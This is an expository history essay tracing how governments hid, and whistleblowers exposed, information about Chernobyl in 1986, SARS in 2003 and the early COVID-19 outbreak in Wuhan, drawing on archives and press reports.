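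Foreigners had trouble checking any of this. The foreign ministry closed Kiev to diplomats and foreign journalists on 30 April, according to a French news agency report in the archives of the Bulgarian agency BTA. When Steven Strasser of Newsweek did visit in early June, the KGB assigned 27 people to the case and later reported that he had spoken only to its own agents and sources, according to Euromaidan Press' *Chornobyl nuclear disaster was tragedy in the making, declassified KGB files show*. Promote Ukraine's *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public* recounts that a French correspondent tried to take soil and water from Pripyat out of the country in October 1987, and the KGB swapped the samples for clean ones. The KGB could tamper with physical evidence like this inside the Soviet Union, but Moscow could not do the same with the fallout in Sweden.

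### The Politburo hears about the reactor

On 3 July 1986 Shcherbina presented the government commission's findings to the Politburo. *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (National Security Archive, 1986) shows that he called the operators' mistakes the key cause. But he also said that design flaws had turned those mistakes into the largest accident in the history of nuclear power. The effect of steam on the reaction was twice as strong as the designers had projected, and the control rods could add to this effect when they first entered the core. He said that "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous". The commission's experts expected an international inspection to "ostracize" the type, and he proposed building no new plants with it.

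Alexander Meshkov, first deputy minister of the ministry that had designed the reactor, insisted the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev told him he was defending his "professional pride". Bryukhanov, by then dismissed as director, said he had not known the reason for the 15-rod limit or that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. He had a motive to plead ignorance, but INSAG later reached much the same conclusion about what his staff had known.

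Valery Legasov, first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, said that specialists had known about the RBMK reactor's weak spot for 15 years. He accepted part of the blame but would not call the reactor a bad machine. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) records Gorbachev recalling an older Pravda article, signed by Legasov, that had called the nuclear industry a benchmark of safety.

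Within days the KGB had a list of 26 kinds of information about the accident to classify. Its copy, the Wilson Center's *Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident* (1986), is dated 8 July, and the first item is the true causes of the accident. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Information Subject to Classification concerning Questions Associated with the Accident* (1986), a version stamped on 28 July, marks this item "secret". A single soil measurement was only "for official use", but soil measurements for a whole region were secret, as was the number of people working in high radiation. In September 1987 Shcherbina approved another decree that kept almost all data on the environmental damage from the public.

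Meanwhile, newspapers carried a simpler explanation. *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (1986), in New Zealand's The Press, gave the Soviet version on 21 July. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman blamed badly prepared experiments, Smale (1986) reported for the Associated Press.

### What the experts told Vienna

From 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists led by Legasov explained the accident to foreign specialists at the IAEA in Vienna. Their 382-page report heavily emphasized the operators' negligence but conceded that steam in the core increased the reactor's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. It also listed planned modifications, including longer control rods and richer fuel. Foreign experts had expected less, and the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*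 (1986), which INSAG wrote, praised the "frank and open presentation".

The Soviet experts disclosed one of the two design faults that Shcherbina had described in July, the effect of steam, but not the other, that the control rods could raise the reactor's power as they went in. Legasov, at least, had been at the July meeting and had helped to lead the investigation, so the omission cannot have been due to ignorance. The classification list suggests that the omission was probably deliberate, though it does not show who decided on it. The list cannot have been applied without exception, since the delegation told the conference a good deal about the causes.

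Western analysts used the Soviet delegation's own data to find a fault the delegation had not mentioned. The data covered the positions of the control rods, the power level and how the power was spread through the core. When analysts tried to reproduce the accident from these figures, some found that steam alone could not easily produce so fast a surge. They proposed that the rods had started adding reactivity when the operators tried to shut the reactor down. Soviet experts first confirmed this at a conference in 1987, according to INSAG-7, the revised report published by the IAEA in 1992.

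INSAG-7 also cleared the operators of several charges. The first report had accused them of breaking the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling system, but the rules allowed this if the chief engineer approved, and he had. The operators had blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as their procedures required, and INSAG no longer thought that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. They had supposedly disabled the protection against low water in the steam separators, but it had still worked at a lower setting. The claim that running below 700 megawatts was banned rested on what Soviet experts had told INSAG in conversation during the week after the conference.

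In 1986 INSAG could not check the operating rules itself. It found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct others. The Politburo knew more than the public about the reactor's faults, but it too had heard false accusations against the operators. In July, for example, Shcherbina told it that disconnecting the emergency cooling was "categorically prohibited".

### Those who spoke

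Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of Pravda, spent 4 to 9 May in the area around the plant and then wrote to the Central Committee. In the letter, translated by the National Security Archive, he argued that local leaders could have evacuated Pripyat, even on foot, before the government commission arrived, but that nobody would take responsibility. He claimed that the radiation in the town had been evident within an hour, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that civil defence had no working radiation meters. He was more convincing about Kiev, where he blamed the panic mainly on official silence. Residents had noticed that the leaders' families were leaving, and about a thousand people were queuing at the party's own ticket office. Gubarev saw less panic in the region where the party secretary, Revenko, had kept local officials informed.

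Gubarev criticised powerful people, but he did so in a secret letter sent through the proper channel, so he risked his career more than his liberty. Legasov had more to lose. He could not expose the reactor without exposing his own institute, and in Vienna he told only part of what he knew. He later dictated his memoirs on to tape. The website that carries an English translation, *Tape 4 side A* (2019), introduces the tapes with his remark that it was "in a way my duty to tell what I know". Legasov died by suicide in April 1988.

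Gorbachev had been promoting *glasnost*, or openness, since before the accident, but at first it changed little. Geist found that a party circular of 8 May 1986 assured propagandists that the population was receiving prompt and full information, and ordered them to destroy the circular after reading it. By late 1988, people could demand information from the leadership without going to prison for it. Officials were then obstructing the publication of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account by Grigori Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the response to the accident. In November the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had spent almost seven years in internal exile until December 1986, complained to Gorbachev. According to the National Security Archive, Sakharov thought it absurd that foreigners should know more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens did, and told him he would make the work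 widely known abroad. Earlier, such a disclosure could have led to prosecution. An English translation of a book by Medvedev, *The Truth about Chernobyl*, was published in New York in 1991.

The clean-up workers, known as *liquidators*, had less protection than a famous physicist. In October 1986 a group of them wrote from a sanatorium in the Kharkov region that they had no winter clothes, no doctors who understood radiation sickness and none of the housing the authorities had promised. Pravda's chief editor passed the letter to the Politburo. The Central Committee condemned the workers' "unacceptably heartless" treatment and ordered officials to deal with their complaints. The letter had worked as an internal warning, but the party was less receptive in 1989, when a worker named Grigory Lepin tried to found an independent association. His draft charter let members oversee the clean-up and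 the money spent on it. The party committee in Slavutich, the new town built for the plant's workers, called the association "inexpedient" and refused to approve its founding conference, which never took place.

Even under glasnost, the Politburo minutes stayed secret. Yaroshinskaya, a journalist from Zhytomyr, had been investigating the accident since 1986 and had become a member of the Soviet parliament, but she and her colleagues received the minutes only after the failed coup of August 1991 and the ban on the Communist Party. When officials refused to let her copy them that December, she took them to the newspaper *Izvestia*, which had a photocopier. By her own account, she feared for her family if the Communists returned to power, but she opened the safe again, took the original of the first protocol and left a copy in its place. She published the minutes in Moscow in 1992. By then the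 state that had classified them no longer existed, so the risk was smaller than she could have known when she opened the safe.

### What the Stasi kept

Few people outside the Russian government can see the KGB's central files in Moscow. But the files of its Ukrainian branch are open, as are many files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which exchanged information with the KGB about Chernobyl. Cassidy spent three years reading Stasi files. Both services kept detailed records of hospital admissions, deaths, radiation levels, ruined crops and contaminated livestock, but only the highest officials saw the figures. According to the files, everyone else was to be told that there was "absolutely no danger". Cassidy concludes that both services worried mainly about their countries' reputations. This is her interpretation, but it agrees with Geist's findings on the party and the KGB in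 Ukraine.

Many East Germans could receive West German television and knew that their government was lying. They also expected Western broadcasters to exploit any Communist failure, so they did not know whom to believe. Some stopped buying milk and vegetables. The Stasi proposed selling the surplus to West Germany, reasoning that if more people shared the contaminated food, nobody would eat a dangerous amount. West Germany then began turning back vehicles that gave off too much radiation, and junior Stasi employees had to wash them.

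## How did Jiang Yanyong break the secrecy around SARS?

### Guangdong

In China in 2003, regulations from 1996 made any new infectious disease a state secret from its first patient until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke sooner risked punishment. Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist, explained this in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Dangerous Secrets* (2003), the record of a discussion held in Washington that May. A 1989 ministry notice also forbade individuals to give foreign media any information about epidemics, according to Liu's *Regulating SARS in China*.

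Officials who kept quiet ran less risk. The law on infectious diseases required provinces to publicise epidemics promptly and accurately, but only after the ministry had authorised them. The law also listed the diseases officials had to report, and "atypical pneumonia", as doctors then called SARS, was not on the list.

At first, reports did move up the hierarchy. On 2 January 2003 a team of experts went to the city of Heyuan and concluded that a virus was causing the illness. A week later, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, a Guangdong newspaper's website ran the headline "The Appearance of an Unknown Virus in Heyuan is a Rumor". Experts from the ministry and the province then investigated more cases in another city, Zhongshan, and sent a report to the provincial health bureau on 27 January. It was marked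 "top secret", so only the province's top health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. By the time the bureau sent a bulletin to hospitals, most health workers were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. Huang repeats this account in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) and adds that the report did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. Liu writes that the report did contain rules for handling patients.

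The "top secret" stamp probably did more harm than the three lost days. Because of it, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces, and health officials in neighbouring Hong Kong did not receive the report.

On 8 February, ordinary people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began sending each other a text message that read "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou." Zeitlin's *SARS and the Chinese Media* repeats a Chinese newspaper's figures of 40 million transmissions that day, 41 million the next and 45 million on 10 February. That would be at least four a day for each of the city's ten million people, so the figures may include other messages.

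The rumour reached foreign health workers on 10 February through ProMED, an open e-mail and web service for reporting and discussing outbreaks. In a post titled *Pneumonia*, Cunnion (2003), a doctor and health consultant, asked whether anyone knew about an epidemic in Guangzhou. Cunnion had received an e-mail that morning about someone in a teachers' chat room who lived there and said that hospitals had closed and "people are dying". The account was third-hand and gave no numbers, but it appeared a day before WHO received its first official report.

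Guangdong's health officials announced the province's 305 cases at a press conference on 11 February. When a reporter asked why they had waited so long, the province's health director replied that 305 cases was not many and that the only reason for announcing the figure was "social panic". By the director's own account, rumours had forced the announcement. Another reporter asked whether Hong Kong should restrict travel from Guangdong, and an official answered that the disease had not been found in Hong Kong. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong took it to a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried it abroad.

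The province's leaders had disagreed about going public. Zeitlin, relying on the Washington Post, reports that the party secretary, Zhang Dejiang, wanted to keep the ban on reporting, but the governor, Huang Huahua, allowed the *Guangzhou Daily* to print the figures. For about a week after that, Guangdong's newspapers could question how officials had handled the outbreak. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped them on 23 February, although the Jamestown Foundation's *SARS Crisis* attributes the ban to the national propaganda authorities and dates it to 25 February. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, was due to meet in Beijing on 5 March to complete a change of national leadership. When WHO issued a worldwide alert about SARS on 15 March, the propaganda authorities told the Chinese media not to report it. In early April, nearly a quarter of Beijing residents aged 18 to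 60 still did not know what SARS was.

### Beijing's military hospitals

By then the disease had been in Beijing for a month. Liu traces the outbreak to a woman named Xu, who fell ill on her way home to Shanxi province from a business trip to Guangzhou. Doctors in Shanxi had heard nothing from Guangdong and did not recognise the disease. On 28 February she moved to Beijing's No. 301 Hospital, one of the best in the country, where the doctors did not recognise it either and put her in a ward with three other patients. (Huang says the hospital admitted its first case on 2 March.) She infected several people there before moving to No. 302, a hospital for infectious diseases, where both her parents later died of SARS.

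Both hospitals belonged to the People's Liberation Army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals. The army's hospitals did not report to the health ministry and withheld their SARS figures from it until mid-April. *Dangerous Secrets* describes how Beijing's city government also kept the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership because it feared disturbing the congress.

But the ministry must have known something. According to Jiang Yanyong, a surgeon at No. 301, ministry officials called a meeting of hospital leaders in early March, after an elderly couple had died of SARS at No. 302. The officials said that Beijing had SARS cases and forbade the hospitals to publicise what they knew, in order to "ensure stability" during the political meetings. A second doctor confirmed the order to TIME (2003).

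It is less clear when the national leaders knew. On 2 April the premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a cabinet meeting that heard a briefing from the ministry and declared SARS "under effective control". Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS* cites a report by John Pomfret of the Washington Post that by 7 April Wen was talking about the army's failure to report its cases. Mulvenon's *The Crucible of Tragedy* reports that on the same occasion the head of China's disease control centre told Wen there would have been no epidemic in Beijing if civilians had controlled the military hospitals from the start. An official familiar with the leaders' briefings told TIME, in *Tale Of Two Countries*, that the leaders must have known their assurances were false. Wen may have been misled on 2 April, but if Pomfret's report is right, he knew by 7 April that the figures were incomplete.

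### The letter

On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a televised press conference that Beijing had seen 12 cases of SARS and three deaths. He teased a cameraman who was wearing a mask and said that China was safe "with or without a mask". According to Liu, WHO then took Beijing off its list of affected areas.

Jiang saw the broadcast at home. He was 71 and semi-retired, a Communist Party member and former chief of surgery at No. 301, with a rank equivalent to an American major general's. He already knew that the figures were wrong. Liu writes that he had started making inquiries after his best friend caught SARS at the hospital, and TIME (2003) reported that he had spent much of that day talking about SARS with colleagues and former students. After the broadcast he telephoned doctors at No. 309, which the army had made its main SARS hospital. He wrote in his published statement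 that the hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, of whom seven had died. At work the next morning, the doctors and nurses who had seen the broadcast were furious.

On 4 April he sent a signed one-page statement to China's state television and to Phoenix, a broadcaster in Hong Kong. His name and two home telephone numbers were at the top. Neither station replied. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* dates the statement to 3 April, and accounts differ on whether he sent it by fax or e-mail.

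Four days later the statement reached Susan Jakes, a Beijing correspondent for Time magazine, who tells the story in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong*. She had been struggling to find doctors who would speak to her, so she called a well-connected friend who had grown up in the city. The friend, who had been about to call her, asked her to ring back from a "safe" telephone outside the office, then told her about the statement and sent it to her. She called one of the numbers on it, and after some persuasion Jiang agreed to meet her that afternoon.

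Before the meeting, another source let her listen in on a conversation with a relative at a Beijing military hospital. The relative's account corroborated Jiang's in nearly every detail. The magazine also sought official comment, but a duty officer at No. 309 "wasn't clear about this matter" and would not discuss patients.

Jakes met Jiang in a hotel tea house near his hospital. He asked to see her copy of the statement and made corrections and additions, which is probably why the published version describes a transfer of patients on 6 April, two days after he first sent the statement. He also explained how he had confirmed each piece of information. Jakes offered to leave out his name, but he refused because he thought people would find the statement far more credible with it. She remembers that Time published the story that night, 8 April, though Huang and Mulvenon give the date as 9 April.

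Sources disagree about the number of cases Jiang reported. The published text gives 60 patients and seven deaths at No. 309, while Mulvenon gives six deaths. The Japan Times' *The man who tore down the cloak of silence* (2003) says he knew of 50 cases at his own hospital. Fewsmith gives at least 120 cases at three military hospitals, and Liu gives 146 (46 at No. 301, 40 at No. 302 and 60 at No. 309). PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) reported 106 for the whole of Beijing. Some of these figures cover different hospitals or different days, and Jiang was still collecting information when he met Jakes. The ministry may also have counted more strictly than the doctors, since China required more evidence than other countries before confirming a case. But the lowest figure is still more than four times the minister's total, and less than two weeks later the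 government published a number higher than any of them.

### From 37 cases to 339

By the end of the day after publication, Jiang had taken calls from dozens of reporters, and the army had told him to stop talking to foreigners. A deputy health minister gave a new total of 22 cases in Beijing and told reporters, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." On 11 April, WHO added the city to its list of affected areas (*Affected areas, status of SARS outbreaks in individual countries*, 2003).

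WHO's inspectors now wanted to see the military hospitals. Huang writes that they gained access on 9 April, but VOA's *WHO Still Unable to Visit SARS Patients in Chinese Military Hospitals* (2003) reported on 15 April that they were still waiting. The inspectors visited hospitals No. 301 and No. 309 that same day.

The hospitals had prepared for the WHO inspectors. A doctor at No. 309 said that staff had moved 46 SARS patients to a hotel on the hospital grounds, leaving about ten in the ward. At the China-Japan Friendship Hospital, staff loaded 31 infected colleagues into ambulances, which drove around the city until the inspectors had gone. A letter from a medical source described how No. 302 had emptied its two SARS wards, though the inspectors only met officials there and never toured the wards. These details come from TIME's *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (2003), which had more than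 one source for the events at the first two hospitals. Despite the army's order, Jiang was also still passing information to Jakes.

Another of the magazine's sources, a retired doctor who had treated senior party officials, had seen an internal ministry report of 200 to 300 confirmed cases in Beijing. The ministry publicly admitted to 37. So by mid-April the ministry had much more accurate figures than it was publishing, whatever the army had withheld from it earlier.

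The inspectors were only partly deceived. On 16 April Alan Schnur of WHO estimated that Beijing had had 100 to 200 cases, partly from what health workers had told him. His colleague Wolfgang Preiser said that the military's reporting system did not seem to connect with the city's, according to PBS NewsHour's *SARS in Beijing Worse Than Chinese Officials Reported* (2003). But Preiser told VOA, in *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003), that Chinese officials had asked the team not to describe in detail what it had seen in the military hospitals unless the defence ministry approved. Doctors could give reporters the numbers that the inspectors withheld.

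Jakes believes Jiang's example encouraged these doctors, though most would speak only anonymously. One at No. 309 told TIME (2003) about dozens of hidden patients and then stopped, explaining, "I'm young and I can't afford to lose my job." Zhu Chunwu, an infectious disease specialist who had attended medical school with Jiang, later said that hundreds of people may have had more accurate information than he did. Zhu felt he should have spoken out himself, and doubted he would in future. Jiang had less of a career left to lose than the young doctor, and his seniority made him harder to dismiss as a rumour-monger.

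On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339, or to 346 in Mulvenon's account. The party removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, from their posts. Within a week the official count had almost tripled, according to TIME's *How Bad Is It*.

### Why did the government change course?

In December 2003, Time named Jiang its Asian Newsmaker of the year and wrote that without his courage the government "might not have been forced to deal forthrightly with the disease". Time had published his letter, so it was also praising its own story. The government faced at least two other pressures in spring 2003.

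Some of the pressure came from abroad. On 2 April WHO advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first advice of its kind in its 55-year history. That day the cabinet discussed SARS and China finally let WHO's experts into Guangdong, and the next day the minister held his press conference. Foreign pressure could therefore make officials respond, but their response included a false figure for Beijing that WHO accepted at first. From Jiang's letter, WHO learned which hospitals to ask about, and reporters got a named witness whose claims they could check with other doctors. WHO did not advise against travel to Beijing until 23 April, three days after the government had revised its figures, so that advice cannot have caused the revision, although the leaders may have feared it was coming (WHO 2003).

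The other pressure came from a struggle within the leadership. Hu Jintao had become party leader in November 2002, but his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, had kept command of the armed forces. Zhang had been Jiang Zemin's personal physician, while Meng was loyal to Hu. Mulvenon therefore reads the two dismissals as a trade in which each camp lost one official. He also cites a journalist's claim that Hu persuaded the army to release its figures. Jiang Zemin made no public comment on the epidemic until 26 April.

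Hu could gain from exposing a cover-up in hospitals that answered to his rival's army, but their rivalry is a weaker explanation for the timing, because the two men had been sharing power uneasily for months. Nobody seems to have planned the dismissals far ahead, either. On 17 April the party's top leaders ordered officials not to conceal cases, and the next day the state news agency named Zhang and Meng as deputy heads of a new SARS task force. On the morning of 20 April, officials were still telling foreign reporters that Zhang and Meng would appear at that day's press conference. Fewsmith points out that their replacements, Wu Yi and Wang Qishan, had the experience and connections to make reluctant bureaucracies cooperate, which suggests that the leaders wanted to do more than get back at a rival faction.

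If Wen already knew on 7 April that the army was hiding cases, the letter cannot have alerted him. Its main effect was probably to make continued denial useless. Beijing had hundreds of patients, many of them hospital staff, and a large foreign press corps, so the truth would probably have come out eventually. Without Jiang, it might have taken weeks longer, while cases were rising fast.

### What happened to Jiang

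Jakes remembers seeing Jiang on the front pages of leading newspapers and on billboards near her office. Mulvenon found the official response cooler. The official media did not acknowledge Jiang until June, when *Beijing Weekly* put him on its cover. According to Hong Kong media, the army was watching his movements, and he needed permission from his hospital's propaganda department to speak to journalists. An internal circular criticised him for giving the figures to foreigners while serving as a military doctor. Liu mentions a Chinese scholar who accused Jiang of treason.

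The government was now more open about case numbers, but it still policed what private citizens said. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumours" by telephone or online. On 23 April, three days after the government admitted to more than 300 cases, the *People's Daily* reported that Beijing police had arrested someone for sending messages about an "undiagnosed contagious disease" in the city, on the grounds that Beijing had never had one.

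In February 2004 Jiang wrote another letter, this time about the army's killing of civilians around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. He had been in charge of his hospital's 18 operating rooms on the night of the killings, when 89 people with gunshot wounds arrived within two hours. He described this to China's leaders and called on them to reverse the party's official verdict on the events, and he also sent the letter to the international press. Jakes suspects that Jiang's success with SARS, and the lack of serious punishment for it, had emboldened him.

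This time the authorities detained him and his wife, Hua Zhongwei. They questioned him every day and tried to convince him that he had imagined what he saw in the operating rooms. The leaders had been able to blame the SARS cover-up on a minister and a mayor, and they needed accurate figures to stop the epidemic. The letter about Tiananmen gave them nothing they needed, and it challenged a decision the party's leadership had made. Jiang eventually went home without recanting, but the authorities kept him under varying degrees of surveillance for the rest of his life.

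Jiang was still performing surgery in his eighties. In 2015 he brought a laptop to the hotel where he and Jakes used to meet, to show her pictures of his recent operations. He died on 11 March 2023, aged 91, after catching COVID-19, which Jakes thinks probably killed him. His funeral was small and closed to the public, and she saw no mention of his death in China's official media.

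## What happened to the Wuhan doctors, and how did word of COVID-19 get out?

### A reporting system to prevent another SARS

After SARS, Chinese health officials tried to build a reporting channel that local politicians could not block. Their online system, which started in 2004, let officers at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing see a patient's details within hours of a hospital entering them. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the agency, puts the cost at 730 million yuan in the South China Morning Post's *Why did China’s multimillion-dollar early warning system fail*.

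The system also covered diseases that did not yet have a name. Doctors could log a patient who did not respond to the usual treatment as a case of "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). According to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, the system had helped with bird flu in 2013. In November 2019 China CDC warned the public of plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. More than 8,200 officials had taken part in an online epidemic drill that July. A few months earlier the agency's director, Gao Fu, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

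Wuhan's hospitals did not use the reporting system for the new pneumonia in December 2019. The first cases were entered on 3 January, four days after Beijing learned of the outbreak. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better*, the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Even with the software, each city's disease control centre still answered to the local health commission and government, and hospitals answered to party officials too. Hospitals had grown used to consulting the local health authorities before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders.

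Shao Yiming, a China CDC virologist, thought Wuhan's leaders had expected the outbreak to fade away like a burst of bird flu. Some doctors later said they had not known how to report a disease that was not on the standard list. But the category for unexplained pneumonia existed for such diseases, and health officials had held a training meeting on these cases as recently as October.

### Zhang Jixian

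Zhang Jixian, head of the respiratory department at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, was the first doctor to report the outbreak, and she did so through the ordinary hierarchy. On 27 December she told her superiors about three patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and the hospital informed the district's disease control centre. The hospital reported four more patients two days later. The authorities later honoured Zhang for being the first to report.

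Her first three patients were members of one family, and none of them had been to the Huanan seafood market, where most of the other early patients had worked or shopped. Dali Yang points this out in an interview, *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024). A family falling ill together suggested that the disease might pass between people. But from 3 January Wuhan's health commission counted only patients who had visited the market or been in close contact with an infected visitor, a rule that would have excluded this family.

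Officials had an obvious interest in a low count, but Yang also attributes the rule to some leading experts' fear that a broader definition would leave them with too many people to test during flu season. These experts remembered that SARS had come from market animals and expected the new virus to have the same source.

### Ai Fen

Ai Fen directed the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, a few kilometres from the market. She told her story to the Chinese magazine *People* in March 2020, and Science Integrity Digest (2020) published the interview in English. Soon after 4 p.m. on 30 December, a colleague showed her a laboratory report on one of the hospital's patients that listed "SARS coronavirus". She broke into a cold sweat. She phoned the hospital's public health and infection offices and stopped the head of respiratory medicine, who was passing her door. Then she circled the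 result in red and sent a photograph of the report to a former classmate and to the doctors in her department.

The laboratory had mistaken a close relative of the SARS virus for the SARS virus itself. A gene-sequencing expert called this a "small mistake", according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese news magazine Caixin. Two other companies had already correctly identified the virus as a new coronavirus, but their findings had stayed among doctors, researchers and officials. The mistaken result spread much further because it contained the word "SARS", which people in China remembered.

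At 10:20 that night the hospital passed on a message from the city's health commission telling staff not to release information about the pneumonia, in case it caused panic. The authorities would investigate any leak that did. On the morning of 2 January the hospital's disciplinary office summoned Ai. An official accused her of spreading rumours and told her that the hospital's leaders could no longer hold their heads up at meetings. Ai had to tell the 200 or so people in her department, by telephone or face to face, to say nothing about the disease, even to their spouses. She said she was not fit to stay in her post and asked for a break, but the official refused.

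Ai kept quiet outside the hospital and concentrated on protecting her staff. She made them wear masks from 1 January. The hospital would not allow isolation gowns because they might cause panic, so her staff wore them underneath their white coats. On 11 January she learned that one of her nurses had caught the disease. At an emergency meeting, the hospital had the diagnosis changed from a suspected viral pneumonia to "scattered infection of both lungs". That same day, Caixin reports, the city's health commission repeated that no medical workers had been infected.

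By late March, more than 230 of the hospital's 4,000 medical staff had been diagnosed with COVID-19, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan, according to Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020). Ai believed that her own department had suffered less than others because it knew of the danger. Yet about 40 of its staff fell ill, according to another translation of the interview, ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*. That is roughly one in five, compared with one in seventeen across the hospital. Emergency staff met far more infected patients than their colleagues did, so the comparison does not show that her precautions failed. But the evidence supports her claim better on how severe the illness was than on how many were infected. She said the worst cases were in departments such as breast surgery and ophthalmology, which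 nobody had thought to warn.

### Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in his early thirties, worked at the same hospital, though Ai did not know him. On the afternoon of 30 December he wrote to a group of his medical school classmates on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. He told them that doctors had confirmed seven cases of SARS from the market, and shared the laboratory result and a scan. *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate* (Cui, 2020), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that he asked them not to spread the news but to have their families take precautions. He added a correction, saying that the infection was a coronavirus and that laboratories were still working out which type. Screenshots of his messages soon spread across the internet.

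Hospital officials questioned Li the next day and asked him to confess to spreading the messages. On 3 January he went to a police station, where officers spent an hour and a half with him and gave him a reprimand to sign. In the translation by Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, the police accused him of "making untrue statements" about seven SARS cases and of seriously disrupting social order. They asked whether he could stop his illegal behaviour, and he wrote "Yes" and added his fingerprint. They warned him that he would be punished under the law if he carried on, and he wrote that he understood.

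The police were right that these were not cases of SARS. But Li's advice to his classmates was also right, and his error would not have harmed anyone who followed it. He went back to work and fell ill on 10 January, after treating an infected patient.

### Eight "rumour-mongers"

Wuhan's police had meanwhile announced that they had dealt with eight people for posting false information about the pneumonia. National television broadcast the news on 2 January, according to Kang (2021) in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations. The police called the eight "netizens", but later reports identified them as doctors. Many accounts count Li among them, but he did not go to the police station until the day after the broadcast, so either the police had already dealt with him in another way or he was not one of the eight.

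The announcement reached far more doctors than a private reprimand could have. "It was truly intimidation of an entire profession," Dali Yang told the Associated Press. The silence that followed came partly from fear and partly from officials making it harder to report cases. According to a leaked report from Wuhan Central Hospital, a district disease control official told the doctor in charge of infection reports to wait for permission from above. A case counted only if the patient tested positive and a laboratory in Beijing then sequenced the sample. Internal China CDC bulletins show no new cases for almost two weeks from 5 January, a period that included Hubei province's annual political meetings.

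Some doctors kept trying. Yang mentions one major Wuhan hospital that broke central regulations by running its own tests in early January, concluded that the disease was contagious and tried to inform the authorities.

### The leaked notices

On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, and an unidentified person posted both online the same day. The notices may have had more effect than any of the doctors' messages, because readers could see that they came from the authorities. In Beijing, Gao Fu, who had great confidence in the reporting system, learned of the outbreak from social media and raised the alarm. The first team of experts reached Wuhan the next morning.

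The notices also reached ProMED, the e-mail service that had carried a rumour about Guangzhou in February 2003. In New York, the epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack heard from a regular contributor about a message on Weibo, a Chinese social network. She posted an alert about three hours later, just before midnight on 30 December (early afternoon on 31 December in Wuhan), according to the Canadian science news site Pieuvre. The alert, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), consisted of a machine-translated Chinese news article about the notices and a request for more information. It gave subscribers news of an official document, whereas the 2003 post had relied on a stranger in a chat room.

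On 31 December the city's health commission admitted to 27 cases in a public statement and said there was no clear sign of transmission between people. WHO's office in China found the statement on the commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021), and WHO's epidemic intelligence staff saw the news on ProMED. The Chinese government, however, maintains that it informed WHO at once. WHO formally asked for details on 1 January. Under international rules China had up to 48 hours to respond, and on 3 January it reported 44 cases and no deaths.

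Taiwan's disease control agency had also seen the online reports and e-mailed WHO on 31 December to ask about them. Taiwanese officials later argued that the e-mail had hinted that the disease was contagious by mentioning patients in isolation. WHO replied that the e-mail had not mentioned human transmission. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a background paper by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose inquiry WHO's member states had requested.

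### The genome

Laboratories in other countries need a new virus's genetic sequence to make a test for it. Several Chinese laboratories had all or most of the sequence before the end of December. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital had sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old market deliveryman to Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou. On 27 December the company telephoned to say that the patient had a new coronavirus but, unusually, did not send the results. It also shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing and sent executives to Wuhan to warn officials. Two other companies soon reached similar conclusions, but none of the three dared go public, according to the Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*.

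One scientist, Ren Lili, a virologist at the same academy, did try to publish. On 28 December she submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public US government database. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, heard nothing more and removed the sequence from their queue on 16 January. A committee of the US Congress revealed the submission four years later. Ren has not explained publicly why she did not resubmit it, but within a week of her submission an official order prohibited such publication.

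That order came in two stages. On 1 January an official of Hubei's health commission telephoned a sequencing company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On 3 January the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, forbade laboratories to publish anything about the disease without permission. It also told laboratories that already had samples to hand them to institutions chosen by the government or destroy them "on the spot". U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* contains the full 3 January document.

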